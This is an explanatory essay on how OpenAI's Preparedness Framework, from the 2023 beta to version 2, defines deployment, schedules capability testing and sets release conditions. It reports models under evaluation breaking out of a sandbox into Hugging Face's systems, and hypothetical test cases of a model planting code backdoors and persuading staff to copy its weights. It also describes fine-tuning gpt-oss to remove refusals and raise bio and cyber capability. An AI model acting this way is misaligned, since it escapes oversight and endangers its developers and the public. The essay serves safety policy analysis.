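# How OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats deployment, from the 2023 beta to version 2

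## The two documents and the stages they divide

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for testing its most capable AI models for abilities that could contribute to harm on a very large scale, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or automating cyberattacks. Once a model can do certain things, OpenAI must have certain safeguards in place before it develops the model further or deploys it. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leadership.

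OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) dates from 18 December 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), marked "Version 2" on its first page, replaced it on 15 April 2025. OpenAI adopted both voluntarily. It had announced the project in an update for the UK AI Safety Summit in the autumn of 2023, along with a new team, named Preparedness, to do the research and monitoring. It then presented the beta as one way of meeting the voluntary safety and security commitments it had made in July 2023. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had wanted a guide for recognizing progress in capability and for planning what to do as dangerous capabilities emerged.

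Lawmakers have since made some duties of this kind compulsory. OpenAI covers those in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which responds to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) wrote when publishing it that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for how it manages the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. The duties in the beta and version 2 are therefore mainly voluntary commitments, which OpenAI can change, as it did in 2025.

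### From training to general release

A duty to test or protect a model has to begin at some stage of the model's life. The first stage is training, which can take months. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are working copies of the unfinished model, and researchers test some of these as well as the finished version. Staff then begin to use the model for practical work such as writing code. Release to outsiders often starts with a few trusted customers and widens later. In November 2026, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers and planned to extend access over the following weeks to every approved customer of its program for advanced security work. Some models later reach general release, where anyone can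 use them.

OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's development and deployment into three stages. During research, the company trains and tests models in isolated environments. Internal deployment begins when its employees use a model for practical work, and external deployment begins when people and organizations outside the company get access. Models do not always move through these stages in order, since a developer may continue training a model after release and then release an improved version.

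A duty that begins at release comes too late for some risks, because a model can cause harm or be stolen long before a customer sees it. A thief needs only the weights, the numbers that hold what a model has learned, and these exist from the first checkpoint onward. A model that can run code during a test may also find a way to act outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later wrote that the incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment) alone. Internal use adds another risk, because employees may give the model access to the company's own code and computers. Malicious customers become a risk only at release.

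Starting early has drawbacks, though, because the developer must judge a model that is still changing, and protections slow research. When OpenAI tightened security in its research environments after the Hugging Face incident, it reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

The case of Astra, a model OpenAI was developing in the summer of 2026, shows why it matters at which stage a policy's duties begin. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest level of cyber capability in its policy. On 1 September, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level. Astra remained unreleased for the more than three weeks between the two announcements, so a policy whose duties began at release would have imposed none on OpenAI during that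 time.

Other developers also have to choose when to test their models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists the timing of tests as a feature that such policies share. Its examples include tests during training, before deployment and after deployment.

### The harm that each version covers

The beta covers "catastrophic risk", which OpenAI defined as any risk that could kill or severely harm "many individuals" or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The definition includes existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or future.

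In version 2, OpenAI uses the term "severe harm" for the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The dollar figure is the same as in the beta, but the definition now says "thousands" of people instead of "many". It also no longer mentions existential risk explicitly, although it is broad enough to include it. OpenAI acknowledged that this is a high bar and wrote that its other safety work addresses many harms below it.

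Version 2 sets a higher bar for severity than the document OpenAI wrote for regulators, which counts a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or to $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. An attack that killed 300 people would exceed that document's threshold for deaths but not version 2's.

### The beta's four levels and two scores

The beta has four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which covers a model's ability to act, copy itself and acquire resources with little human direction. For each category, OpenAI described four levels of risk: low, medium, high and critical. Across categories, low means that the risk is not yet a significant problem and critical is the maximal level of concern, but the meanings of medium and high depend on the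 category. In cybersecurity, a medium-risk model makes skilled attackers markedly more productive at key tasks (OpenAI's example is a saving of more than half their time), while a high-risk model can find and develop valuable exploits against well-defended targets without human help. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and expected to refine them.

OpenAI planned to give every model two scores in each category. The pre-mitigation score rates the model without safety measures, and OpenAI wanted it to reflect the worst case it knew of. It therefore planned to test base models with carefully tailored prompts, as well as versions it had trained further for the particular misuse. For the post-mitigation score, it would run the same tests on a version with safety measures in place, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, removing material from its training data, or restricting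 release to trusted users. OpenAI would use the pre-mitigation score to guide security and the design of safety measures, and the post-mitigation score to decide whether the model could go forward. It intended to keep both scores up to date on a Scorecard.

An invented scenario at the end of the beta shows how the scores work together. A newly trained model scores "high" for persuasion before mitigation. OpenAI holds back deployment, protects the model against theft by groups that spread disinformation, and works out safety measures. In further tests, the model still scores "high" before mitigation but "medium" with the measures in place. An outside audit confirms this, and OpenAI clears the model for deployment.

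The beta's core rule allowed OpenAI to deploy a model, meaning release it for use outside the company, only if its post-mitigation score was "medium" or below, and to develop it further only if that score was "high" or below.

### Version 2's two thresholds

In version 2, OpenAI kept the words "high" and "critical" but used them to describe what a model can do instead of the risk that remains after safety measures. A model reaches High capability if its abilities significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. It reaches Critical capability if they present a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new kind of threat, one "with no ready precedent". OpenAI tests for both on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests. Good safeguards may make a High model acceptable for release, but they don't change its classification.

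Version 2 also changed the categories. It has three Tracked Categories, where reaching a threshold can trigger safeguards: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the model itself more capable. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework. It moved nuclear and radiological threats, along with most of what had been model autonomy, into Research Categories, which it studies further before deciding whether to track them.

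Biology gives the clearest view of how the two scales compare.

| Level | Beta: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Version 2: biological and chemical threats |
|---|---|---|
| Low | About as useful as a textbook or search engine | No such level |
| Medium | Meaningfully helps existing experts to create a known threat | No such level |
| High | Enables an expert to develop a new threat, or meaningfully helps anyone with basic training to create a known one | Meaningfully helps people with a basic technical background to create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 |
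| Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, meaningfully helps anyone at all to create a known one, or completes the production process without human intervention | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production process without human intervention |

Both documents use the labels "high" and "critical", but some of the thresholds differ. A model that helped people with no training to make a known biological weapon would have been "critical" under the beta, while under version 2 that ability alone makes it High. Helping an expert develop a new but less dangerous threat was enough for "high" in the beta but does not appear in version 2's thresholds. OpenAI also made the assessment stricter by fixing the point of comparison at 2021, so that a new model cannot seem harmless merely because recent AI models already offer the same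 help.

Version 2's core rule requires a model with High capability to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. A model with Critical capability must also have these safeguards during development. OpenAI uses an internal Safeguards Report to make the case that the safeguards are sufficient.

### Why OpenAI replaced the beta

OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, published ahead of the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, still stated that the company could deploy only models with a post-mitigation score of "medium" or below. It mentioned a revised framework planned for later that year and promised refinements to the company's risk thresholds and mitigation strategies. It did not indicate that OpenAI would replace the deployment rule itself, which the company did two months later.

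OpenAI gave four reasons for the update in version 2, the most important of which was that its models were becoming more capable. Until then, it wrote, its models had been safe to deploy in the areas that the framework tracked because even the most advanced were too limited to pose severe risks in fields such as biology or cybersecurity, with or without safeguards. OpenAI expected this to end soon. It would then have to build reliable safeguards, which takes more planning across the company than measuring capabilities does. OpenAI recalled in 2026 that its models were approaching the High threshold for biology by June 2025, which suggests that the change did come fairly soon.

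The remaining reasons are more practical. Advances in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, let OpenAI improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It wanted automated tests that could keep up. More laboratories were also building frontier models, and OpenAI thought this made it more important to share its latest thinking. Finally, it had gained a year's experience with its own and other companies' safety frameworks, and was more confident about which risks to prioritize.

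In the change log, OpenAI called it a "flawed approach" to rerun the capability tests on a model with its safeguards in place, which is how the beta determined the post-mitigation score. It now preferred to assess each safeguard and its effectiveness more thoroughly. It also removed the "low" and "medium" levels because they "were not operationally involved in the execution" of its preparedness work. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2, describes the result as two clear thresholds that correspond to specific commitments.

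The remark about "low" and "medium" makes more sense if it refers to the line between the two levels rather than the levels themselves, since "medium" was the beta's ceiling for release. OpenAI could deploy a model at either level, so the line between them had no effect on release. Release depended on the line between "medium" and "high", which roughly corresponds to the High threshold in version 2.

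Version 2 appears to be still in force as of mid-November 2026. OpenAI committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year and announced in August 2026 that it would revise it to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment, but it does not seem to have published a successor. When OpenAI declared on 1 September that Astra had reached Critical capability, it linked to the April 2025 announcement of the framework it was applying. Its November rating of GPT-6 Cyber as "Critical" uses the same vocabulary.

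## What counts as a deployment, and what must be tested

Many duties in both versions of the framework begin at deployment, but OpenAI defined the word only once. In a footnote near the start of the beta, it described deployment as "the spectrum of ways of releasing a technology for external impact" and development as "the spectrum of activities to enhance the technology".

### Where the beta leaves staff use

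The beta's definition of deployment is broad enough to include limited releases. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI listed restricting deployment to trusted parties as a possible safety measure, so giving a model to a few vetted customers still counts as deployment.

Use by OpenAI's own staff is harder to classify. When employees use a finished model to draft documents, they are neither releasing it nor improving it, so this seems to be neither deployment nor development. Having the model write training code for its successor is closer to development, because it enhances OpenAI's technology. If employees use it to sort abuse reports from ChatGPT users, that is closer to deployment, because the model affects people outside the company even though none of them has access to it.

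The beta allowed OpenAI to deploy models rated up to "medium" and to develop models rated up to "high". If staff use did not count as deployment, employees could use a "high" model in their daily work for as long as OpenAI kept it from outsiders.

OpenAI also used "deployment" more loosely than its footnote allows. Under the beta's rule on asset protection, the company had to harden its security against theft by the time a model reached "high" risk before mitigation. One measure it might take was "deploying only into restricted environments", meaning that the model would be available for inference (running a trained model to get answers from it) only in those environments. A thief can steal a model whether or not it has customers, so "deploying" here seems to include running the model on OpenAI's own computers for its own staff. The beta's passage on safety measures separates containment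 measures, which address the risks of possessing a model, from "deployment mitigations", which address the risks of "active use". Employees can also actively use a model, so this passage supports the same reading.

The beta's sample Scorecard shows that OpenAI considered the dangers of staff use. It includes an imagined test in which an internal version of ChatGPT, told to hide backdoors in the code it writes, tries to get employees to run that code. In another, a model tries to persuade employees to copy its weights to a new location. OpenAI listed both under persuasion, as abilities to measure. But apart from its security measures, the beta has no rule on what the company must do before employees start using a model.

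### Kinds of deployment in version 2

Version 2 contains no definition of deployment at all. Instead, OpenAI usually put a qualifier in front of the word:

- **External deployment** is the point by which a model with High capability in biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards against malicious users.
- **Large-scale internal deployment** is the point by which a model with High cyber capability needs safeguards against misalignment.
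- **A covered deployment** is one that the framework requires OpenAI to assess.
- **A proposed deployment** is the specific plan on which the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) gives its recommendation.

The phrase "internal deployment" shows that deployment is not limited to release to outsiders, which settles the main question the beta's footnote left open. But OpenAI did not specify how many users or tasks make internal use large-scale. Its core rule for High capability requires safeguards before a model is "deployed", and the rule alone does not make clear whether this includes use by staff. The scheme OpenAI published in November 2026 is clearer because it makes internal deployment a separate stage, with a safety review before it.

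Version 2 also changes what OpenAI assesses. The beta scores each model and uses those scores to determine which models OpenAI may deploy. Restricting access may lower a model's post-mitigation score, but the rule still applies to the model. Under version 2, OpenAI still assesses the model's capability, but it decides whether to proceed with a particular deployment, which is a model with certain features, offered to certain people, with certain safeguards. If the SAG finds the safeguards too weak, it can recommend different conditions for deploying the same model.

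Suppose OpenAI offers a model in a monitored chat service, later lets businesses train it further on their own data, and finally publishes its weights. A malicious user of the chat service has to get past refusals and monitoring. A business customer may be able to train some of the refusals away, and someone who downloads the weights escapes OpenAI's monitoring entirely. It makes sense to judge these releases separately because their risks differ so much.

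How OpenAI measures a model's capability depends partly on how it plans to deploy the model. OpenAI wants its tests to approximate what an attacker could get the model to do, so it adjusts them to the access attackers are likely to have. It gives the example of fine-tuning a model, or training it further for a particular purpose, if the weights will become public. The same model might therefore test as more capable if OpenAI plans to publish the weights than if it plans to keep them private.

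### When testing is due

In the beta, OpenAI committed to running its tests "continually", as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability. That included tests before, during and after training, with periodic checks of unfinished models. It also included new tests after any major algorithmic breakthrough and whenever effective compute more than doubled.

Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in method. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half the computation, using it on the same hardware for the same time doubles the effective compute. Using twice as many chips as well quadruples it.

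OpenAI did not specify the baseline for the twofold rise. Suppose each test resets it, and a five-month training run adds computation at a steady pace, ending at ten times the effective compute of the last model OpenAI tested. The run passes two, four and eight times that level after one, two and four months, so OpenAI would test at about those points. The longest gap, two months, comes late in the run, when the model is already far more capable than at the start. The compute rule alone would therefore have been fairly loose, but OpenAI also promised to catch any non-trivial change.

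Testing under the beta did not depend on a launch. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, the Preparedness team finds a much better way of prompting models and forecasts that cyber risk will become "critical" within six months, once a new model finishes training. The team reports this immediately, although the model is unfinished and the scenario mentions no plan to release it.

Version 2 requires testing mainly before covered deployments. OpenAI must run a set of automated tests on every covered model before deploying it. It will also choose "an appropriate checkpoint during development" for earlier tests if its forecasts and threat models (accounts of who might cause a harm, and how) suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before external deployment.

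OpenAI described its testing more broadly in the introduction to version 2, where it wrote that it tests models before deployment "and during development". This could be a general promise to test during training or a summary of the conditional rule that follows. Either way, version 2 has no schedule for such tests. The twofold compute rule is gone, and none of the twelve entries in the change log mentions its removal. Compute thresholds still matter in the company's document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, where OpenAI noted that the Preparedness Framework does not depend on the thresholds set in law.

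OpenAI can also reconsider its results when no launch is planned. In version 2, it calls any single measurement a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities. OpenAI promises to follow these advances and reassess its tests "as needed". A discovery like the one in the beta's scenario could lead to new tests under this clause, but OpenAI decides whether they are needed.

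### Which deployments version 2 covers

Under section 3.2 of version 2, the framework applies to a new or updated deployment if it has "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" and no existing Safeguards Report addresses the risks that come with that threshold.

The condition about existing reports means OpenAI doesn't have to repeat work. For example, if it has already documented how it protects ChatGPT against misuse of High biological capability, it need not start the process again for a small update to the underlying model. The condition about plausibility is harder to apply, because OpenAI must estimate how capable a model might be to decide whether it has to measure that capability. Results from earlier models help with this estimate, but less so after a sudden advance.

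OpenAI then gives four examples of covered deployments.

Version 2 of the framework covers "every frontier model" that OpenAI plans to deploy externally, such as its reasoning models o1 and o3. The word "every" suggests that OpenAI should test such a model even if an older Safeguards Report already covers its risks. But version 2 does not define "frontier model", so people could disagree about whether a particular release is one.

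An agentic system carries out tasks over many steps, usually with tools such as a browser or a computer terminal. Version 2 covers any such system that substantially increases "the capability frontier", including significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use. This is the clearest case in which internal use alone requires tests. OpenAI did not explain how large an increase must be to count, or whether it measures the frontier by its own best systems or by everyone's.

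An existing model can come back into scope when the conditions of its deployment change, even if its weights stay the same. OpenAI's examples are allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights and adding significant new features. OpenAI must reassess the model if the change is significant and the existing Capabilities Report or Safeguards Report no longer reasonably applies.

Version 2 covers incremental updates and distilled models (models trained on the outputs of another, usually larger, model) when they bring an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability. A footnote adds that when OpenAI distills, fine-tunes or quantizes a model below the High threshold, the resulting model will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that its capability has risen significantly. Quantizing a model means storing its numbers less precisely so that it takes less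 computing power to run.

The rule for updates and distilled models is sensible for routine work, since a smaller copy of a harmless model is rarely more dangerous than the original. Its weakness is that it applies only after OpenAI notices an unexpected increase in capability. Ordinary performance tests may show one, but they don't necessarily measure the abilities that matter for biological weapons or cyberattacks. The footnote also covers only models derived from one below High capability, not distilled copies of a High model, which may or may not have kept that capability.

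When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the SAG makes the final decision. The group has more authority over scope than over releases, where it makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership. Version 2 does not require OpenAI to publish a finding that a model falls outside the framework, so outsiders may not learn that the question came up.

### Scalable evaluations and deep dives

Scalable evaluations, one of the two kinds of capability test in version 2, are automated, so OpenAI can run them quickly on one model after another. For each evaluation, OpenAI sets an indicative threshold in advance, which is a score it will treat as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical capability.

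These tests measure proxies. OpenAI cannot let people build a biological weapon to see whether a model helps them, so it tests the knowledge and skills they would need. Its biology tests cover five stages of creating a threat: forming the idea, acquiring the material, growing it, preparing it and releasing it. They include questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI also tests whether the model can use relevant tools directly, for example to order materials online.

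To avoid underestimating a model, OpenAI tests it with its most capable settings and the best available scaffolds, which are programs that help a model use tools and work through long tasks. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the SAG. If the scores are below the indicative thresholds, the SAG may conclude that the model lacks High or Critical capability and recommend no further action. It can also find that the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for a deep dive.

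Deep dives are slower investigations that add evidence and check whether the automated tests are right. Experts may try to get dangerous help from the model, or an outside organization may evaluate it independently. Researchers may also run a laboratory study to measure how much the model helps people with practical work.

A score above an indicative threshold does not by itself make a model High. OpenAI uses "holistic judgment" about all the evidence, including how reliable each test is. This lets the SAG disregard a bad test, but makes the result harder for outsiders to predict or check.

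A missed danger is more worrying than a false alarm because the SAG may close the case if all the automated tests miss a dangerous ability. After a false alarm, the SAG can order a deep dive and discover the mistake. OpenAI addresses the risk of missed dangers with "periodic deeper dives" that validate the automated tests, but version 2 doesn't specify how often these take place.

### What changed when OpenAI released model weights

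In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two open-weight models that anyone can download and run on their own computers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains why this called for additional tests. An attacker could train the models further to remove their refusals or make them better at causing harm, and OpenAI could not then add protections or withdraw access.

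OpenAI first ran its scalable evaluations on the default version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger model, which scored below the indicative thresholds for High capability in all three Tracked Categories. If OpenAI had planned to keep the model on its own servers, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) could have ended the assessment there. Because OpenAI planned to publish the weights, it also investigated whether attackers could fine-tune the model to High capability in biology or cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

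In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers took the role of a skilled group of attackers with good data, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The group could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but it could do a lot of further training on one. The researchers left out AI self-improvement because the model was not close to High capability in that area and they thought a little more training was unlikely to change that.

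OpenAI researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers, and rewarded it for complying. The model soon refused almost none of these requests, and it scored about as well as before on a test of general scientific knowledge. Safety training thus offered little protection against an attacker with the weights and the skill to retrain them.

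The researchers then trained one version of the model to be as capable as possible in biology. They gave it a web browser and a mixture of public and internal biology datasets. Early experiments had shown that the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. To improve this skill, the researchers used o3 to insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them.

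For cybersecurity, they trained another version on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The model could use a terminal with standard hacking tools and search the web, but they blocked sites that contained solutions.

On long written questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned version beat the approximate expert baseline of 20%, but it did worse than experts at debugging protocols. On the team's four main biology tests, it scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge (practical know-how that textbooks tend to leave out) and lower than o3 on the other three. In separate tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528,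 a competing open-weight model, with browsing.

The cyber training achieved much less. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model the team tested failed every task unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. A well-funded attacker might be willing to make that many attempts when searching open-source code for flaws in private, but they would be hard to hide on someone else's live system.

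The SAG reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in either area, even after this training. OpenAI also found that one or more existing open models came close to the fine-tuned version on most biology tests. It therefore judged that the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that a better attack might have drawn out more capability. Their datasets were fairly small, their tools were simple, and they did not try adding back the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also fine-tuned only OpenAI's model, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its open competitors than it probably was. This strengthens the finding that the release added little, but it does not support the claim that gpt-oss is below High, which depends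 on how close the team came to drawing out the model's full capability.

That claim also depends on where the High threshold is set. The central comparison was with o3, which OpenAI had already placed below High. METR (2025), which reviewed the method before the release, pointed out how much depended on a single biology test. In earlier testing, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations, all except ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to find errors in protocols. METR therefore recommended further checks on ProtocolQA. An earlier version of the test turned out to overestimate performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models.

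METR also asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, such as which expert baselines it would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders could therefore check much of the experiment, but not whether its results fell below the threshold for High.

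METR's review was narrow. OpenAI asked for recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish, although it wrote that this did not change its conclusions. METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. By METR's count, OpenAI adopted only two of the six proposals for additional tests.

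The gpt-oss work went beyond what version 2 requires for a model that stays on OpenAI's servers, but the beta promised something similar for every model. The beta's pre-mitigation tests were to include versions fine-tuned for the particular misuse. Version 2 mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what to do when the weights will become public. This is reasonable as long as outsiders cannot retrain the model. But someone who steals the weights can retrain the model as freely as someone who downloads them, and knowing how much damage the stolen model could do helps in deciding how well to guard it.

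### Five cases under each version

The differences are easier to see in specific cases. The table compares the status of each case and the tests that follow.

| Case | Beta | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases a new flagship model | Deployment; tests due before, during and after training | Covered; automated tests due before release |
| Staff use a new agent that OpenAI does not plan to release | **Unclear** whether this is deployment; tests still due if capability has risen | Covered if the agent is significant and substantially advances the frontier; otherwise **unclear** |
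| Customers gain the option to fine-tune an existing model | Probably deployment; **unclear** whether new tests are due | Covered if the change is significant and the existing reports no longer reasonably apply |
| OpenAI publishes the weights of a model | Deployment; **unclear** how to score refusals that attackers can remove | Covered if the model is new and might reach a threshold, or if existing reports no longer apply; tests should include fine-tuning |
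| OpenAI is testing an unreleased model | Development; tests due throughout training | Tests due during development if forecasts justify them; otherwise due by release, at an **unclear** date |

The beta required OpenAI to measure any significant gain in capability, even in an internal agent, but did not establish whether the "medium" ceiling applied when only staff used the model. Version 2 clearly includes some internal agents and leaves the rest to judgment. For example, an agent only a little better than the last one may fall outside version 2's example about agents but still have some chance of reaching a threshold, so the SAG would have to decide whether to include it.

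Version 2 is clearer than the beta about fine-tuning, which it gives as an example of a change that can require a new assessment. The beta called for tests after any change in capability but did not mention changes in access. Under the beta, one could argue that OpenAI had already tested a fine-tuned version and did not need to test again. But customers who can retrain a model may weaken its refusals, which could raise its post-mitigation score.

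The beta does not discuss publishing a model's weights, but its rules can plausibly be read as restricting it. Post-mitigation tests were meant to reflect the worst known case, which for an open model presumably includes an attacker who removes the safety measures. The post-mitigation score would then be close to the pre-mitigation score, so OpenAI could release weights only for a model that scored "medium" or below with almost no mitigations.

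Astra is an example of an unreleased model under test. OpenAI based its August 2026 warning about the model's cyber capability on evaluations from the previous few days and on expert assessments. The beta would have required such tests during training in any case. Version 2 required a test by the time of release because Astra was a frontier model that OpenAI planned to release. It required an earlier test only if Astra's cyber abilities justified a checkpoint during development, as they could have.

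### Should tests follow launches?

Version 2 can be criticised for tying most compulsory testing to launches, since a model can be dangerous well before then. Late tests also leave less time to prepare. OpenAI made this point in the beta, writing that measures such as hardening security need "adequate lead time". If a company discovers a dangerous ability shortly before a planned release, it has to build safeguards in a hurry or delay the release and disappoint its customers, and it may be tempted to interpret doubtful results favourably.

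Version 2 partly answers this criticism by committing OpenAI to begin work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal finding. This helps only if OpenAI can anticipate the crossing, and the best way to do that is to test the model during training.

OpenAI justifies the new approach by the faster pace of releases that reasoning models made possible. Human studies take too long to repeat for each release, so OpenAI wanted automated tests for routine use and deep dives to check them. Reasoning models also weaken the case for the beta's compute rule. If a better method of reasoning makes a model much more capable with little extra training, effective compute as OpenAI measures it may not double, but a test before each deployment can still catch the improvement.

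This is a good argument for automated tests but a weaker one for the change in timing. Tests quick enough to run before every launch are also quick enough to run on checkpoints during training, so OpenAI could have used them to keep the beta's promise to test throughout training.

When it announced version 2, OpenAI promised "clearer operational guidance" on how it evaluates models. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* agrees that the new version reflects clearer thinking about how tests and safety measures fit together, and welcomes its attention to misaligned models used inside the company, but calls the framework "underspecified". The testing rules support both judgments. They account for changes in access that the beta overlooked, but terms such as "plausible", "significant" and "frontier" give OpenAI wide discretion over when it has to test.

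OpenAI has sometimes tested earlier than version 2 would require. Before it launched GPT-4o in 2024, while the beta was in force, it gave more than 100 outside testers access to the model over several months. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a report on its safety practices, records that the testers worked with snapshots from different stages of training. Version 2 allows OpenAI to do this for any model, but requires testing during training only if OpenAI's own forecasts point to a severe risk before release.

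## The condition for releasing a model with High capability

OpenAI may want to release a model even after tests show that it could help someone cause severe harm, because the same abilities are useful to doctors, programmers and scientists. The beta allowed this if the model got an acceptable score on a second round of tests, while version 2 allows it if OpenAI judges that the safeguards for the particular deployment are good enough.

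### The medium-or-below rule

The beta's limit of "medium" after mitigation applied to each category separately. If the unmitigated model reached "high" in any of the four, or OpenAI forecast that it would, the company could not deploy the model until it scored "medium" or below on the same tests with safety measures in place. OpenAI reasoned that abilities in different fields may improve at different speeds, so it was safer to act when one rose than to wait for all of them.

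The rule still let OpenAI release models that scored "high" before mitigation, as in the beta's persuasion scenario. OpenAI did not describe the safety measures that lower the hypothetical model's score to "medium", which is a large reduction. A "high" model in this category is as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections, while a "medium" one is about as persuasive as an ordinary newspaper opinion piece.

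The beta's sample Scorecard uses invented results to illustrate what OpenAI had in mind. One imagined model writes articles as persuasive as a typical human author's before mitigation, but no more persuasive than low-quality articles afterwards. Another can buy more server space when given extensive scaffolding, but fails after mitigation. In both examples, mitigation lowers the model's test performance by making it less able or less willing to do the task.

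Some safety measures would not affect a test in this way. OpenAI said in the beta that restricting deployment to trusted parties could be an effective mitigation, but a model gives the same answers to test questions whether OpenAI plans to offer it to ten laboratories or to everyone. In its February 2025 update, OpenAI (2025) listed refusals, data redaction, usage policies, usage monitoring, enforcement and alerting partners as deployment mitigations. Only refusals and data redaction change how the model responds. OpenAI would have had to adjust the score to account for the others, and the beta does not explain how.

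### Safeguards Reports and "sufficiently minimize"

Under version 2, OpenAI does not try to bring a model's rating down. OpenAI wrote in the change log that reducing risk "generally does not require reducing capability". The company instead has to show that people cannot use the ability to cause severe harm. The procedure has six steps:

1. OpenAI tests the model, and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) finds that it has High capability.
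2. Staff identify the plausible ways in which the proposed deployment could lead to severe harm.
3. They match each of these routes with safeguards that already exist or that OpenAI should build.
4. For each safeguard, they choose a way of measuring how well it works and a level that it has to reach.
5. They put the results into a Safeguards Report, along with an estimate of the remaining risk and any notable limitations of the evidence.
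6. The SAG judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership.

OpenAI can reuse safeguards, and it expects most deployments to need few new ones. It also promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected.

Version 2 does not define "sufficiently minimize", although much depends on the phrase. When it announced the framework, OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" for what the phrase means in practice. The new procedure requires more detailed evidence than the beta did, but it sets no limit on how much risk may remain. A reader cannot tell whether OpenAI would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance that a release leads to thousands of deaths, or only a one-in-a-million chance.

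Required levels for each safeguard could make the standard more precise, but OpenAI sets these itself and version 2 gives no figures. An appendix gives examples of safeguards and ways to test them, which OpenAI says are not a definitive checklist. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies and wrote *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the standard "super vague". He pointed out that sufficiently minimizing the risk would be the right requirement at any level of dangerous capability, so the phrase reveals little about what OpenAI requires at High.

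OpenAI has a reasonable case for leaving out an overall figure. Nobody can measure the probability that a chatbot will contribute to a biological attack, and a precise limit might give a false impression of rigour. But OpenAI can measure how often skilled testers get past a safeguard, or how long its staff take to stop them, and it could publish minimum standards for results like these.

### Three claims about malicious users

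If a model has High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, version 2 requires safeguards against misuse before external deployment. For every plausible known way of misusing the model to cause severe harm, OpenAI has to support at least one of three claims.

**Robustness** means that malicious users cannot get dangerous help from the model. OpenAI might train the model to refuse, filter hazardous material out of its training data, or alter its internal processing while it runs. The model also has to withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its refusals. To test robustness, OpenAI can have experts attack the model and record how often they succeed with a given amount of time and money. It can also offer rewards to outsiders who find jailbreaks.

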